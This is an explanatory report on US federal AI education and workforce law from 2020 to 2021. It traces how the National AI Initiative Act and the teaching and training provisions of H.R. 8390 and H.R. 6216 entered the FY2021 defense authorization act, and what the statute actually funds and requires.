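# US federal AI education law of 2020–2021 and the National Security Commission on AI's recommendations on skills and training

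## How the US federal government funds education and training in AI

Between the end of 2019 and 2021, the United States Congress wrote its first laws on teaching and training people in artificial intelligence (AI). It placed most of them in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), an annual defense policy law to which members often attach unrelated measures. Some of the provisions concern schoolchildren and university students, and others concern soldiers and civil servants. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (the Commission), a temporary body that Congress had set up, proposed spending far more for the same purposes. The results depended on who runs American schools and on how Congress supplies money. A federal education law that sounds like a national program may only offer grants that Congress has not yet funded.

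### Who runs the schools

States and local school boards, not the federal government, choose the curriculum, set graduation rules and certify teachers. When Congress created the Department of Education, it barred the department's officers from exercising "any direction, supervision, or control over the curriculum" of any school, unless another law authorizes it. The department accordingly states that it does not develop curricula or set state education standards.

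School funding is mostly local too. The department's *Federal Role in Education* puts the federal share of spending on elementary and secondary schools at about 8 percent for the 2012–13 school year, including school lunches and Head Start, a preschool program for poor families. The Center for the Study of Federalism puts the share below 10 percent in recent decades. A new subject such as AI therefore reaches classrooms through separate decisions by fifty states and 14,000 to 18,000 school districts (the department's own counts vary).

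Federal officials can still offer money and attach conditions to it, though this carries political risk. In *What the Department of Education Doesn't Do*, a 2025 post on the department's blog, the former assistant secretary Jim Blew recalls how the Obama administration used financial and regulatory incentives to nudge states toward the Common Core, a shared set of academic standards. After the resulting outcry, Congress reinforced its ban on federal influence over curriculum. Blew wants the department abolished, but researchers without that aim describe its powers similarly. Rachel Perera of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Education Week (2024) that the federal role is "very narrowly defined".

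Within those limits, Congress has acted when it saw a national emergency. An often-cited example is the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which Congress passed after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The act funded loans to college students, graduate fellowships, vocational training, and better teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages in schools, without requiring a federal syllabus. The Commission later named its largest education proposal after this act.

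### The two main agencies

Two agencies, neither of them the Department of Education, do most of the federal work on AI skills. The first is the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research and much of the country's work on how to teach science. Congress gives the NSF money for a particular purpose, the NSF invites proposals, and universities, nonprofit groups and school districts compete for funding. The winners might write a high school course on machine learning or train a few hundred teachers, but school districts don't have to use the results. The NSF can also pay students directly through fellowships and scholarship-for-service programs, in which the government covers the cost of a degree and the student then works for it for a set period. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, now part of the U.S. Code (2020), relies heavily on the NSF to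 support AI teaching in K-12 schools (kindergarten to the end of high school) and colleges.

The Department of Defense is in a different position because it is an employer. When Congress wants officers or procurement staff to understand AI, it can order the Secretary of Defense to train them without going through school boards. The department also runs schools for the children of service members, which are among the few places where a federal agency controls what K-12 pupils study. Like any very large organization, it has difficulty finding instructors, freeing people from their ordinary duties, and making the training count toward promotion.

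### Authorization and appropriation

Congress normally takes two steps to fund a program, and confusing them can lead to misreading AI education law. An authorization is a law that permits a program or agency to exist, sets its rules and may specify a funding amount. An appropriation is a separate law that provides the money. The Congressional Research Service's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* states that an authorization by itself provides no funding.

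In an invented example, Congress passes a law that creates an NSF grant program for training AI teachers and authorizes $100 million for the coming year. The law itself gives the NSF no money, although headlines report that Congress has approved $100 million. Later, the appropriations committees write the bill that funds the NSF and, because the total is limited, set aside only $20 million for the new program. The NSF can now award $20 million in grants. Congress does not owe the program the other $80 million, and that money is not held in an account for next year. If the committees had provided nothing, the program would still exist in law but would have no money to award.

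An authorization often covers several years, and the Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* calls the sums for later years "guidance to a future Congress". The office distinguishes laws that name sums from laws that only create a program or give an agency a duty. Several AI provisions are of the second kind. They require an agency to write a strategy or run a course and to cover the cost from its general budget. For the big entitlement programs, the authorizing law itself determines the spending. But grants and scholarships belong to the part of the budget that Congress decides each year in twelve appropriation acts, which the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process* puts at only about one-third of federal spending.

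A recommendation is further from funding than an authorization, because Congress has not voted on it. The newsletter Federal Budget IQ, in *AI Commission Makes Bold Funding Recommendations* (2021), added up the Commission's proposals for all purposes, from microchip factories to diplomacy, and got more than $170 billion over several years. It advised readers to treat the figure as aspirational, because budget limits would keep Congress from approving it. When four commissioners appeared before two House subcommittees that March, the subcommittee members asked no direct questions about the overall sums.

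### Why AI education ends up in a defense bill

The NDAA is an authorization. It grew out of a 1959 rule that Congress must authorize spending on aircraft, missiles and ships every year, which Congress later extended to nearly the whole defense budget. Pat Towell of the Congressional Research Service explains in *FY2021 National Defense Authorization Act* (2021) that the law for fiscal year 2021 authorized $731.6 billion but provided none of it. Its amounts do not bind the appropriators, though Towell adds that they have historically been a reliable sign of which items in the defense budget request Congress will support. This pattern probably does not hold for an NSF education program added to the bill, because the program is not in the defense budget request and a different appropriations bill funds the NSF.

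The NDAA attracts lawmakers because Congress has enacted one every year since 1961, while most other bills die in committee. In March 2018 Elise Stefanik, a Republican representative from New York, introduced a separate bill to create the Commission, H.R.5356, with eight cosponsors from both parties. House leaders sent it to the Armed Services Committee and several others, including those for education, foreign affairs and science. The last major action in ProPublica's record of the bill is a referral to a subcommittee on 22 May 2018. Less than three months later, section 1051 of the FY2019 NDAA established the Commission. Stefanik chaired an Armed Services subcommittee, and the American Institute of Physics names her as the key lawmaker behind the provision.

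A member who gets a text into the NDAA avoids a separate floor vote and much of the queue in other committees. The House and Senate each pass their own version of the NDAA, so the text then has to survive the merging of the two bills. For the FY2019 law, the House went first with H.R. 5515. In June 2018 the Senate took up that bill and replaced everything after the opening clause with its own text, available in Bill Sponsor's copy of the *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018). People seem to have still been adding to the Senate text, since its second section gives the number of divisions as four but lists five, the last of them "Additional Provisions".

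Members from both chambers, called conferees, then negotiate a single text, the conference report. Each chamber votes on the whole report, without amendments, and it goes to the president. Section numbers can change in the process. The Senate's section 226, on joint AI research in the armed forces, corresponds to section 238 of the final law. More importantly, conferees can rewrite a provision that only one chamber passed, cut its funding or drop it, and no member casts a recorded vote on that choice.

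The FY2021 NDAA, which contained most of the first AI education provisions, was enacted over President Trump's veto. Both chambers approved the conference report in December 2020, the House by 335 to 78 and the Senate by 84 to 13. Trump vetoed it on 23 December. He objected to renaming bases that honored Confederate officers and to limits on withdrawing troops from abroad, and he wanted Congress to revise Section 230, a law on how internet companies handle content. AI was not among the reasons that Towell reports. The House overrode the veto on 28 December and the Senate did so on 1 January 2021, when the bill became law. These votes don't show whether members supported or opposed the AI education provisions.

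Temporary commissions also used the same route. Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in the FY2019 NDAA to advise on cyber defense, and included the commission's top priority, a National Cyber Director, in the FY2021 bill. The AI Commission similarly supplied draft legislative text with its recommendations, so that a willing member could insert it into a bill.

### The Commission and the first executive order, 2018–2019

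President Trump signed the FY2019 NDAA on 13 August 2018. Section 1051 directed the new National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to find ways to speed up the country's development of AI and related technologies for national security and defense. The preface to its *Final Report* lists nine subjects that Congress told the Commission to examine, including competitiveness, research investment, military risk, ethics, data standards, and "workforce and training." Few people saw training as central to the Commission's work in 2018. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Defense Authorization Act Creates New Commission* (2018), highlighted military risk, ethics and data sharing for its clients, but not training. The Commission's later plans for schools and universities were all based on the phrase "workforce and training," which helps explain why it justified them on national security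 grounds.

Members of Congress chose 12 of the Commission's 15 members. Congress had placed the Commission in the executive branch, but Trump (2018), in the *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, objected on constitutional grounds that legislators' appointees could not serve there, and said his administration would treat it as an independent entity. The Commission's role was to advise, and it could not issue rules or fund education. Edwards (2018), in *FY 2019 NDAA to Authorize $10M for AI National Security Commission*, reported that its budget for the first year was $10 million.

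According to Inside Global Tech's *NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI in National Security Context* (2018), the National Security Commission on AI was due to deliver its first report 180 days after the law took effect and to end on 1 October 2020. The 180 days ran out in February 2019, before the commissioners had properly started. They date the beginning of their work to that spring, and they delivered an initial report in July. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 2500* (2019), the House version of the next defense bill, included an extension, and Congress gave the Commission more time. The Commission published interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020 and its final report on 1 March 2021. It spent its last months pressing the president and Congress to carry out its advice, and closed on 1 October 2021.

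On 11 February 2019, President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2019), a directive to federal agencies that launched what the administration called the American AI Initiative. One of the order's five guiding principles is that the country must train current and future workers to develop and apply AI. One of its six objectives is to train researchers and users through apprenticeships, skills programs and education in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), with an emphasis on computer science. This objective also covers federal employees.

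Section 7 required agencies that give education grants to "consider AI as a priority area within existing Federal fellowship and service programs". The eligible programs included high-school and graduate fellowships, awards for young university faculty, scholarship for service, and direct commissioning, by which the armed forces bring in specialists as officers. Agencies had to prefer American citizens where the law allowed and report their plans each year to a White House committee on AI, which had 90 days to send recommendations to its counterpart on STEM education. The list also includes programs that build AI into courses to personalize lessons. These programs teach with AI rather than about it, and later federal policy often does not distinguish between the two.

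The instruction applies only to "existing" programs. Trump created no new program and could supply no new money, since only Congress appropriates funds, and the order's closing provisions make all of it "subject to the availability of appropriations". An agency could comply by favoring AI applicants for fellowships it already offered, at the expense of applicants in other fields. The day after the signing, American Action Forum's *What's in the New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) listed the level of education funding among the biggest unsettled questions. A senior administration official told the Associated Press that the plan had no funding details and that the money was up to Congress, according to the National Law Review.

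## The 2020 bill to fund AI lessons for schools

The 2019 executive order left AI education to programs that agencies were already running. In September 2020, two House members proposed a new program in which the NSF would pay for developing AI lessons for public schools. Their bill, H.R. 8390, never got out of committee, but its main sponsor announced in December that the House had passed it as part of the FY2021 NDAA. The NDAA provides for grants for AI education in schools. Most of that provision's wording came from an older, larger bill, however, and the law omits the most specific parts of H.R. 8390.

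### A high school senior's idea

Nathan Wang was a senior at Shaker High School in upstate New York when he suggested to his representative, Paul Tonko, that the government expand AI teaching in K-12 schools. Tonko, a Democrat, is one of the few engineers in Congress. Wang was a first-year biomedical engineering student at Johns Hopkins University by the time of the December announcement, according to Saratoga Today's *Local High School Senior Affects National Change*.

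Tonko introduced the bill on 24 September 2020 with one cosponsor, Guy Reschenthaler, a Republican from Pennsylvania. LegiScan's *US HB8390* (2020) gives the official title, which describes a new NSF grant program "to develop instructional content on artificial intelligence". Tonko's announcement called the bill the Artificial Intelligence Education Act.

On the day the bill was introduced, the House referred it to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, which oversees the NSF, and the Committee on Education and Labor, which handles schools. ProPublica's *H.R.8390* (2020) lists no later action, and LegiScan marks the bill as having died in committee. Congress had little time to act, because the bill was introduced less than six weeks before a general election and would lapse if not passed before the new Congress began on 3 January 2021.

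### What the bill proposed

According to the website Legilist, the bill would have required the NSF to start awarding grants by 1 January 2022, through a competition open to institutions of higher education and to state and federal research agencies, among others. The winners would research how to develop teaching content for public elementary and secondary schools, in the form of a "comprehensive and structured series of exercises". The exercises would have to suit each grade level and teach the principles behind AI, how it works, and the ethics or social implications of using it. The winners would also give teachers instructions on how to teach the material where they needed help.

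The requirement for each grade level is the most ambitious part, because it implies a planned progression. To invent an example, seven-year-olds might sort pictures by a rule, and seventeen-year-olds might train a small image classifier and examine its mistakes. Such exercises in every year of school would have been close to a national course in AI, though schools could presumably have ignored them, as they can ignore other materials that the NSF pays for. The ban on federal control of curriculum would not have been an obvious obstacle, because it applies to officers of the Department of Education.

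The NSF would have set up and appointed a review board to choose the grant recipients. The agency's own staff usually make such decisions, with advice from outside experts. LegiScan lists performance measurement and academic assessment among the bill's subjects, so the bill probably also dealt with evaluating the results. Legilist's summary gives no dollar figure for the grants.

### The Noyce teacher scholarships

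H.R. 8390 would also have changed the Robert Noyce Teacher Scholarship Program, a scholarship-for-service program. The NSF gives grants to universities, which give scholarships to STEM majors who want to teach.

Under the U.S. Code, a scholarship pays at least $10,000 a year and at most the full cost of attending the university. Full-time students can receive one for up to three years, starting no earlier than their third year of college. For each year of support, the student owes two years of teaching in a high-need school district, so a student supported for three years owes six years of service, which must be finished within eight years. People who already have a STEM career can get a stipend of at least $10,000 for one year of retraining and then owe two years of teaching. A recipient who leaves during the first year of service must repay the whole amount, if necessary as a federal loan.

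Teaching counts toward this debt only if the graduate works as a "mathematics and science teacher". Congress added computer science to the definition of that term in 2015 and cybersecurity in 2017, the latter through another NDAA. H.R. 8390 would have added teachers whose curriculum "incorporates, to a substantial degree, quantitative data analysis". That wording is not specific to AI, and it might have allowed a mathematics graduate to work off the debt by teaching economics or geography if the course included enough data work.

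Congress did amend this definition in the FY2021 NDAA, but differently. Section 5401(e)(2)(C) only inserts "and artificial intelligence" after "computer science", so a "mathematics and science teacher" is now a "science, technology, engineering, mathematics, or computer science and artificial intelligence, including cybersecurity, teacher". The practical effect is probably small, because computer science teachers already qualified and an AI course would usually fall under computer science. Congress did not change the neighboring definition of which professionals can get the stipend, which covers computer science and cybersecurity but does not mention AI.

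### The announcement of December 2020

On 8 December 2020 the House approved the final text of the FY2021 NDAA by 335 votes to 78. Tonko announced the same day that his Artificial Intelligence Education Act had passed the House as part of it, and Saratoga Today reported this with the vote count. The vote was on the whole NDAA, and the House did not vote separately on AI lessons.

Section 5401 of the Initiative Act, which was part of the NDAA, directs the NSF to fund AI research and education. Subsection (e)(1) orders the agency to award grants for AI education from kindergarten to postdoctoral training. Tonko was referring to this passage. Saratoga Today reported that his act would, among other things, raise awareness of "potential ethical, social, safety, and security risks" of AI, promote curriculum development and support equitable access. These items appear almost word for word in subsection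 (e)(1). The newspaper did not mention exercises for each grade or a review board, so Tonko's office seems to have described the text the House had just approved, not the bill he had introduced in September.

Tonko thanked Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Democratic chair of the House science committee, for her "tireless work". Johnson had introduced her own bill, H.R. 6216, on 12 March 2020, six months before H.R. 8390. She introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) with Frank Lucas, the senior Republican on her committee, and four other members. LegiScan's *US HB6216* (2020) lists 17 sponsors, 11 Democrats and 6 Republicans. The bill also died in committee, but the NDAA took over its name, its structure and much of its text.

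Johnson's bill covered schools from the start. The International Society for Technology in Education (2020), a nonprofit that promotes technology in teaching, endorsed it the day it was introduced, calling it a bipartisan effort to prepare students to lead in AI. When Tonko introduced H.R. 8390, Johnson's bill already had strong backing in the science committee and provided for NSF grants for AI education in schools.

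### Which words came from which bill

The table compares the parts of each text that concern schools. The last column is based on the enacted version of the *National AI Initiative Act*.

| | H.R. 6216 (March 2020) | H.R. 8390 (September 2020) | Section 5401 (law from January 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of education | K-12 to postdoctoral, plus adult learning and retraining | Public elementary and secondary schools | K-12 to postdoctoral, plus career training and informal education |
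| Recipients named | Colleges, universities and nonprofits | Colleges, universities, and state and federal research agencies | Colleges, universities and nonprofits |
| Lessons | Curriculum development, as an optional use of a grant | Exercises for each grade on the principles, mechanics and ethics of AI | Curriculum development, as one of five purposes of the grants |
| Help for teachers | Training for new and serving K-12 teachers, as an optional use | Teaching instructions where needed | Only the Noyce amendment |
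| Special board to choose recipients | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for starting | None | 1 January 2022 | None |
| Noyce scholarships | No change | Adds teachers whose curriculum relies on data analysis | Adds AI to computer science |

Two of the five purposes in subsection (e)(1) repeat H.R. 6216 exactly. One is to develop a diverse workforce for AI, and the other is to spread understanding of "artificial intelligence principles and methods" so that workers and the public can use AI products and adapt to the changes that AI causes. The quoted phrase was in Johnson's bill in March, before the similar "principles" and "mechanics" of H.R. 8390. The purpose concerning risks also comes from H.R. 6216, but the wording changed from the "implications" of AI systems to their "potential" risks.

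The remaining two purposes are curriculum development and equitable access to K-12 AI education. Both also come from H.R. 6216, which listed them as things recipients *could* use the money for. The law lists them among the grants' purposes, which gives them more weight. Tonko's office may have asked for this change, made between March and December, since it brings Johnson's text closer to the aim of H.R. 8390, but the three texts don't show whether it did.

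The Noyce amendment is better evidence that H.R. 8390 influenced the law. Johnson's original section on the NSF does not change the scholarships. Tonko's bill would have rewritten the definition of a mathematics and science teacher, and the law amends the same definition. The wording differs, though, and an NDAA had added cybersecurity to that definition only three years earlier, so the drafters could have had the idea independently.

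The opening line of subsection (e)(1) may also contain a fainter trace of H.R. 8390, a bill to research the development of lessons. H.R. 6216 offered grants for "education programs", while the law offers them for AI "education research, development and related activities". But education research and development is also a standard description of what the NSF funds, so the overlap is weak evidence that the wording came from H.R. 8390.

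### What the law left out

None of the parts that made H.R. 8390 a distinct program survived. Without the exercises for each grade, the NSF has no duty to produce a course that covers all the years of school. It can satisfy the order to promote curriculum development with a single high school unit, a summer camp or a set of college modules. Each of these may be worthwhile, but they need not add up to a sequence that a school district could adopt. Without the review board, the agency chooses projects through its ordinary procedures. Losing the board may have mattered least, since the NSF already runs competitions and a new board would have taken time to set up.

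The missing deadline made the law harder to enforce. Under H.R. 8390, anyone could have checked on 1 January 2022 whether the grants had started. Subsection (e)(1) of the law requires the NSF to award grants but does not specify when, how many or of what size. Congress authorized money for section 5401 as a whole and reserved none of it for school lessons. Another subsection directs the NSF to improve AI teaching through its "existing programs", a phrase also used in H.R. 6216 and similar to the instruction in the 2019 executive order. Tonko and Reschenthaler had wanted the agency to establish a new program.

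The enacted subsection on education dropped provisions for teachers from both bills and mentions schoolteachers only in the Noyce amendment. H.R. 6216 had listed training and professional development for K-12 teachers among the uses of the grants, and H.R. 8390 had offered teachers instructions to go with the lessons. The NSF can still fund teacher training as part of improving K-12 teaching, but Congress did not specifically ask for it.

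### Whether the bill "passed"

Members of Congress often say that a bill has passed when a larger bill absorbs its content, and sometimes this is fair, as it would be for Stefanik's bill to create the Commission. Tonko has a weaker case for saying this of H.R. 8390, because the House never voted on it and the law did not create the program it described. Congress did enact the bill's general aim, federal grants for AI education in schools, but Johnson's bill would have pursued that aim even without Tonko's.

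The enacted text is not Tonko's bill, H.R. 8390, and a reader who looks up that bill to find out what the NSF must now do will be misled. The claim still has a reasonable defense, because Tonko wanted the NSF to support AI teaching in schools, and after 1 January 2021 the law required it to. The law also covers colleges, job training and the general public, which H.R. 8390 did not. A member with a two-sponsor bill and three months left in the session could hardly have hoped for a better result, and supporting a colleague's larger bill is a normal way to get one.

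In December 2020 Tonko still hoped that the president would sign the measure. In *Teaching the next generation about AI*, an October 2023 interview with the New York politics magazine City & State, he said that the act "was passed and signed into law" and that it was "delivering the tools needed to teach AI across the nation". No president signed it, since the NDAA became law over Trump's veto. Section 5401 doesn't support his statement about tools either, because a duty to award grants does not show that any lessons reached classrooms. Other members evidently still see a gap. FastDemocracy's *HR 10315* (2026) records a House bill of 8 September 2026 for grants to establish and expand AI curricula in elementary and secondary schools, this time from the Department of Education.

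## Education and training in the National AI Initiative Act

The grants that Tonko welcomed in December 2020 take up one paragraph of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (the Initiative Act), which became Division E, a self-contained part of the FY2021 NDAA. Most of the Initiative Act concerns research, technical standards and coordination between agencies, but provisions on education and jobs appear throughout. These give duties to the president, White House committees and above all the NSF.

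### The route into the defense bill

Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, introduced S. 1558 on 21 May 2019. ProPublica's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* lists a workforce pipeline for AI science and technology among the bill's aims, and shows no action after the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee that day. Heinrich then offered a $2.2 billion, five-year plan as an amendment to the FY2020 NDAA, with one Republican and one Democratic cosponsor. The plan was partly meant to build an "AI-ready workforce", according to his office's *Heinrich Files Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as Amendment to Defense Bill*. Congress had still not enacted an initiative when Johnson and Lucas introduced H.R. 6216 in March 2020.

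Their proposal looked likely to pass as a standalone bill. In *House SS&T Committee Introduces Bipartisan AI Research Bill* (2020), the Computing Research Association, which represents university computing departments, gave it "a better than reasonable chance of passage" and expected the science committee to approve it by the end of March, "pending any further schedule chaos caused by the pandemic". The committee never took it up. The pandemic is a likelier explanation than opposition, since the committee's chair and its senior Republican had written the bill together.

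On 1 July, Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat, offered the text as an amendment to the defense bill in the House Armed Services Committee. The House Armed Services Committee (2020) grouped it with more than fifty other amendments in a package that members could approve with one vote. The package also included two sets of recommendations from the AI Commission, one offered by Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, and the other by Stefanik. The committee's list describes Horn's amendment only as "Establishes a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative."

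The House took up the defense bill on 20 July and passed it the next day. The Congressional Record's *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2020) includes the Initiative Act as Division E. On the floor, members also added a center for AI at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), according to the House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson Applauds Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence Initiative in NDAA* (2020).

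A second bill, S. 3891, came from Senators Cory Gardner, Gary Peters and Roger Wicker. The American Institute of Physics says it included NSF traineeships for graduate students and a pilot program of research grants. The pilot program was probably the model for a similar one in section 5401(f) of the final law. According to Vote Smart's *Senate Committee Passes Gardner, Peters, Wicker Bill to Advance Artificial Intelligence Research* (2020), the Commerce Committee approved S. 3891 with an AI scholarship-for-service program attached, which the Commission had recommended. Neither the traineeships nor the scholarships are in Division E.

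The education provisions probably decided few members' votes on the final bill. In the House debate on 8 December, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 6395* (2020), Adam Smith, the Armed Services chair, spoke of AI only as something the Pentagon had to get right. He also told members that this was the only conference report they would vote on that session, which suggests that a separate AI bill would have had little chance of passing both chambers. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, shared Trump's complaint about Section 230 but argued that the issue lay outside the bill's subject and deserved its own debate and vote, an objection that could also have been made to Division E.

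Congress overrode Trump's veto of the NDAA by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *US HB6395* and the legal blog Inside Global Tech. These majorities were 79 and 86 percent of the members voting, above the two-thirds required. The Initiative Act, though titled "of 2020", became law with the rest of the NDAA on 1 January 2021.

The National AI Initiative Act became law as part of H.R. 6395, which is named for Mac Thornberry, a retiring Texas congressman. A separate bill with the same title, H.R. 6216, died in committee, according to LegiScan. Some press accounts say the Act stalled in Congress, which is true only of that bill. Reporters who search for the title may find the bill's record instead of the law.

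### Duties and permissions

In a federal statute, "shall" normally imposes a duty and "may" gives an official a choice, but summaries of the Initiative Act often blur the two. Under the Act, the NSF's director "shall" establish a network of research institutes, if Congress appropriates money for the program, and "shall" establish AI centers of excellence. The *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), describes the director as "permitted" to establish the institutes and "empowered" to establish the centers.

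The table lists the main education and workforce provisions of the Act as enacted. Where the law sets a deadline as a period after enactment, the table gives the calendar date.

| Section | Who must act | What the law requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5101 | The president | Set up the Initiative and support AI education from K-12 to job training | Which agencies act, and on what scale |
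| 5103 | Interagency Committee | Coordinate federal AI education and training; write a strategic plan by 1 January 2023 | Which departments join the committee |
| 5104 | Advisory Committee | Report to the president and Congress by 1 January 2022, then at least every three years | Whether anyone follows the advice |
| 5105 | NSF | Sign a contract for a workforce study by 1 April 2021 | Any response to the findings |
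| 5201 | NSF | Set up a program for AI research institutes, if Congress appropriates money | The number of institutes, and whether other agencies also fund them |
| 5401(e)(1) | NSF | Award grants for AI education | Number, size and timing |
| 5401(e)(2) | NSF | Set up faculty recruitment grants and technology ethics fellowships | Number, size and timing |
| 5401(e)(3) | NSF | Establish national centers for technical education in AI | Timing, and which activities the centers take on |

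The Act sets deadlines for the planning and advisory duties but not for the duties to fund teaching. An NSF director who never opened the faculty program would be ignoring an order from Congress, but the agency would not have missed a deadline. A university would probably have little basis for suing over a competition that was never held, so enforcement falls to Congress, through hearings and the annual budget.

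### Coordination, advice and a study

Section 5101 gives the Initiative four purposes, one of which is to prepare "the present and future United States workforce" for AI in every part of the economy. H.R. 6216, the March bill, had the same purpose and also aimed to maximize the benefits of AI for all Americans. By December, a purpose about coordinating civilian research with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies had replaced the latter, a change that suits a defense bill. The listed activities still include support for schools, colleges, job training and informal education, so that workers and the public can "create, use, and interact with" AI systems. The word "create" was not in the March bill, and it extends the aim from people who use AI to people who build it.

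The Interagency Committee is one of two bodies that must turn these purposes into plans. It consists of federal officials, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) helps lead it. Its strategic plan must set goals, priorities and metrics for several subjects, including how agencies will "support and coordinate Federal education and workforce training activities related to artificial intelligence". H.R. 6216 did not include this item in its outline of the plan, so Congress strengthened the place of education, at least on paper.

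It weakened the committee's membership requirements, however. The House bill had required 18 agencies to sit on the committee, including the Departments of Education and Labor. Under the enacted section 5103, an agency joins when its head and the OSTP director agree that it should. Education and Labor, the departments with the most contact with schools and job training, can therefore stay off the committee that coordinates AI education and job training. The committee's yearly budget report must break down spending for six agencies (Commerce, Defense, Energy, Agriculture, Health and Human Services, and the NSF), again without Education or Labor. The report does not have to separate education spending from research spending. Congress also dropped a requirement that the yearly report assess how well agencies were carrying out the plan.

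The Advisory Committee is responsible for part of that review. The Secretary of Commerce appoints its members from universities, companies, nonprofit and civil rights groups, and federal laboratories. H.R. 6216 gave the committee nine topics to advise on, none of them about workers. Section 5104 of the final Act lists thirteen. One covers the possible consequences of "technological displacement" (the loss of jobs to machines), the use of AI for job training, and ways to support training for occupations that lead to "economic self-sufficiency" for people who face barriers to employment and for historically underrepresented groups, including minorities, people on low incomes and people with disabilities. This is the Act's most direct treatment of people who might lose their jobs to AI, but it only requires the government to hear advice.

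Section 5105 requires the NSF to contract with the National Academies, private nonprofit bodies that advise the government on science, for a study of AI's current and future effect on the American workforce. The study must cover the effects on jobs in different sectors, the new jobs and skills that employers will need, and the data that researchers lack, and it must make recommendations. Congress set a deadline of 1 January 2023 for the report and added the education and labor committees of both chambers to its recipients. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 6216, National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) includes an endorsement of this study in particular from the Partnership for Transportation Innovation and Opportunity, a group concerned with jobs and self-driving vehicles.

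### Education at the research institutes

Section 5201 provides for AI research institutes, partnerships that work for five years at a time on a single sector, such as education, health or farming, or on a general problem, such as making AI trustworthy. To qualify as an institute, a partnership must support curriculum development, research experience for students, and professional development for faculty at the undergraduate, graduate and professional levels, whatever its subject. It must also support "workforce development" in AI fields and try to bring in underrepresented communities.

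An institute on AI in farming would thus have to do some teaching, but it could teach only university students, because the education requirement doesn't extend to K-12 pupils. H.R. 6216 included two-year programs in its list of education levels. The law omits them, although it names community colleges as possible partners. An institute may spend its award on outreach to widen participation in AI work, and could choose to include schools in that outreach.

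Other provisions in Division E cover training in less depth. The NOAA center must train the agency's own staff to use AI, and Congress authorized $10 million for the center for fiscal 2021 only. The Department of Energy's research program must advance "workforce needs", which the section does not explain. Section 5106 sets up a task force to write a plan for a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers and students shared computing power, data and educational tools. The law does not order anyone to build the resource.

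### Grants, faculty and two-year colleges

Section 5401(e) contains the Act's main instructions on education. Its opening paragraph requires grants for programs that serve five aims: a diverse workforce, awareness of AI's risks, new curricula, fair access to AI lessons in schools, and wide public understanding. It makes more sense to read this list as a description of the grants taken together, which leaves the NSF free to favor some aims over others. Because the paragraph joins the aims with "and", a strict reader could instead conclude that every program must serve all five, so that a summer camp for rural teenagers would also need to cover ethics and workforce.

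H.R. 6216 defined K-12 education as elementary and secondary education. The law narrows this to education provided by "local educational agencies", which in practice means public school districts.

H.R. 6216 had included a finding that the AI education pipeline was "failing to both retain researchers and adequately support educators". Section 5401(e)(2)(A) addresses this with grants that universities can use to recruit new professors in AI and related fields, including technology ethics. The money can pay a new professor's salary and benefits during the academic year for up to three years. The university then pays for a professor who may stay for thirty years, so the grant mostly helps institutions that already plan to expand and want to do it sooner. The program's stated purpose is to "recruit and retain", but the permitted uses cover only new hires, so a department can't use the grant to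 match a company's offer to a professor it already has.

Congress restricted who could apply. Historically Black, tribal and other minority-serving institutions qualify, as do institutions in states that take part in an NSF program for places that receive little of its research money. The only others eligible are doctoral universities with "a high level of research activity" in the Carnegie Classification, a standard way of sorting American universities. That classification had a separate, higher category for "very high" research activity, so the wording seems to leave out most of the leading research universities, which had less need of help. The statute does not explain the choice, but the list would spread AI teaching to institutions that are outbid for staff.

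The technology ethics fellowships go to established professors in the social and behavioral sciences, ethics, law and related fields. A fellow gets up to a year's salary and money for courses in AI, and is expected to start research with AI specialists and advise graduate students. The March bill would have required an ethics statement with every research proposal to the NSF. The Computing Research Association endorsed the bill but doubted that this was the best way to make researchers think about ethics. The law only requires the NSF to report to Congress on options for such statements.

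For two-year colleges, Congress used an existing program, Advanced Technological Education, which supports the training of technicians. The Initiative Act requires the NSF to establish "national centers of scientific and technical education" for AI under the 1992 law behind that program. It also raises the permitted number of such centers from 10 to 12, which left room for two AI centers if the other ten places were full. The centers may, but do not have to, develop and test curricula, create certifications for two-year programs, and study how to retrain adults on the job.

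These programs pay institutions and professors, and section 5401(e) has nothing comparable for students in AI. H.R. 6216 would have created two programs for them. Universities would have received grants for graduate traineeships, covering tuition, internships in industry or government, and compulsory courses in technology ethics. The NSF would also have awarded its own fellowships to master's and doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Only citizens, nationals and permanent residents would have been eligible for the fellowships or the tuition money. The House Science Committee advertised "scholarships and traineeships at NSF" in its one-page summary for the bill's launch, *H.R. 6216, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020). The loss of these programs matters for the workforce aim because paying for degrees is the most direct way for the federal government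 to get more AI specialists. The NSF can still support AI students through its general fellowships, where they compete with students in fields such as chemistry and biology.

### The authorized money

Section 5401(g) authorizes appropriations to the NSF for five fiscal years.

| Fiscal year | Authorized for section 5401 |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $868.00 million |
| 2022 | $911.40 million |
| 2023 | $956.97 million |
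| 2024 | $1,004.82 million |
| 2025 | $1,055.06 million |
| Total | $4,796.25 million |

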